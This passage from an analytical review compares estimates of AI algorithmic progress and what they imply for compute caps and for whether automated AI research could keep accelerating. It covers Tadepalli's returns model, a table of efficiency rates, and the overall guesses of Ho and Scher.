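The last row is hard to believe because it implies that, within three years, a model trained with a ninth of the compute of the nanochat run that matched GPT-2 (4.3 × 10^19 FLOP) could match a 10^24 FLOP model. The row for 20-fold progress isn't much more plausible, since it allows only about three times the nanochat run's compute. Fast catch-up rates were measured over periods of a few months to about two and a half years, and they probably can't continue for long at a fixed level of capability.

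The threefold rate at the low end of Barnett's range has the opposite problem, because it leaves out post-training and distillation, both of which a developer could use to get around a cap. Barnett's conclusion that a long pause would require some limits on AI research doesn't depend on the highest rates, since even threefold progress a year would cut the compute needed 27-fold in three years.

Forethought is less worried about progress under a cap. If most past improvements helped mainly because training runs were growing, the threefold rate overstates what researchers could achieve with runs of a fixed size. But this argument is about loss, and recent catch-up on benchmarks has happened in fairly small runs. A stronger reason to expect a slowdown is that an effective cap would prevent anyone from training better teacher models for distillation.

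### Whether AI research could speed itself up

The choice of rate matters even more for forecasts of AI systems that do AI research. Tadepalli holds compute and human staff fixed and separates two kinds of improvement. Capability is the share of research tasks AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much research AI gets done on those tasks per unit of inference compute.

Both are necessary in Tadepalli's model. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people become a bottleneck. If only capability improves, the same compute has to cover more and more tasks. Progress keeps accelerating only if both of these ratios are above 1:

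- efficiency returns = growth of efficiency / growth of research staff
- capability returns = k × s × growth of time horizon / ((1 − σ) × growth of research staff)

The growth rates are in natural logarithms. The parameter k describes how research work is spread across tasks of different lengths. Its central value of 1.31 means that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. The share of horizon growth due to better software, s, is 0.46. The parameter σ, which measures how easily one research task can substitute for another, is 0.61.

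Capability returns are 3.45, well above the threshold, but efficiency returns are only 1.07. Staff numbers at leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold a year, so efficiency has to improve faster than that for its returns to exceed the threshold. The table shows how the result changes with the rate of efficiency progress.

| Source of the rate | Yearly factor | Efficiency returns |
|---|---|---|
| Small models on OLMES benchmarks | 1.57 | 0.52 |
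| Loss experiments | 2.1 | 0.86 |
| Tadepalli's pooled estimate | 2.5 | 1.07 |
| Perplexity records | 2.8 | 1.20 |
| Index of 38 benchmarks | 6 | 2.08 |
| Scher's overall guess | 20 | 3.48 |

The loss-based rates lie on both sides of the threshold, and the two fastest rates in the table are far above it. Every row except Tadepalli's uses training efficiency, which is only a stand-in for the inference efficiency required in the model. Falling inference prices make up half the weight in Tadepalli's estimate.

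The other half of the weight is on three training-based rates, none of which is a fast benchmark estimate. One comes from image recognition. Another is only about 9% a year, based on the 2.6-fold gain over eleven years that Gundlach and colleagues attributed to improvements whose benefit doesn't depend on scale. This seems too low, because switching from LSTMs to Transformers would also have helped a developer with a fixed amount of compute. The first version of the same study implies a 1.58-fold gain a year at a fixed 10^18 FLOP, and using that rate instead would raise efficiency returns from 1.07 to 1.14.

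Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs, and progress kept accelerating in 49% of them. The share was 0% among the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% among the fifth with the fastest. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability. The model leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments, which could be a serious bottleneck.

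### Two overall guesses

Anson Ho's overall guess in Epoch AI's newsletter is that algorithmic progress is 10-fold a year (80% interval 2 to 50). Scher's is 20-fold (2 to 200), but the two guesses cover different things. Scher's covers only catch-up progress, over roughly 2023 to 2025 and the following year. It includes the benefits of distillation and post-training, but most of the data behind it leave out the compute used for post-training. Ho's covers the reduction in training compute needed to reach a given capability, includes post-training compute, and doesn't separate catch-up from frontier progress. These differences in definition could explain some of the twofold gap, and the intervals are so wide that the two guesses hardly disagree.

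If each guess is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, Ho's implies about a 17% chance that the rate is below 3, and Scher's implies about 15%. They differ more on rates above 60, with a chance of 8% on Ho's guess and 27% on Scher's. The 3-to-60 range that Barnett cites therefore has about a 75% chance of containing the true rate on Ho's guess and 58% on Scher's.

Moving from 3-fold to 10-fold progress about doubles the growth rate, and therefore the estimated returns to research effort. Even so, Ho leans against runaway acceleration, because many past gains may have depended on larger training runs. Ho puts the chance of a 100,000-fold efficiency gain within a year of automating AI research at around 15%.
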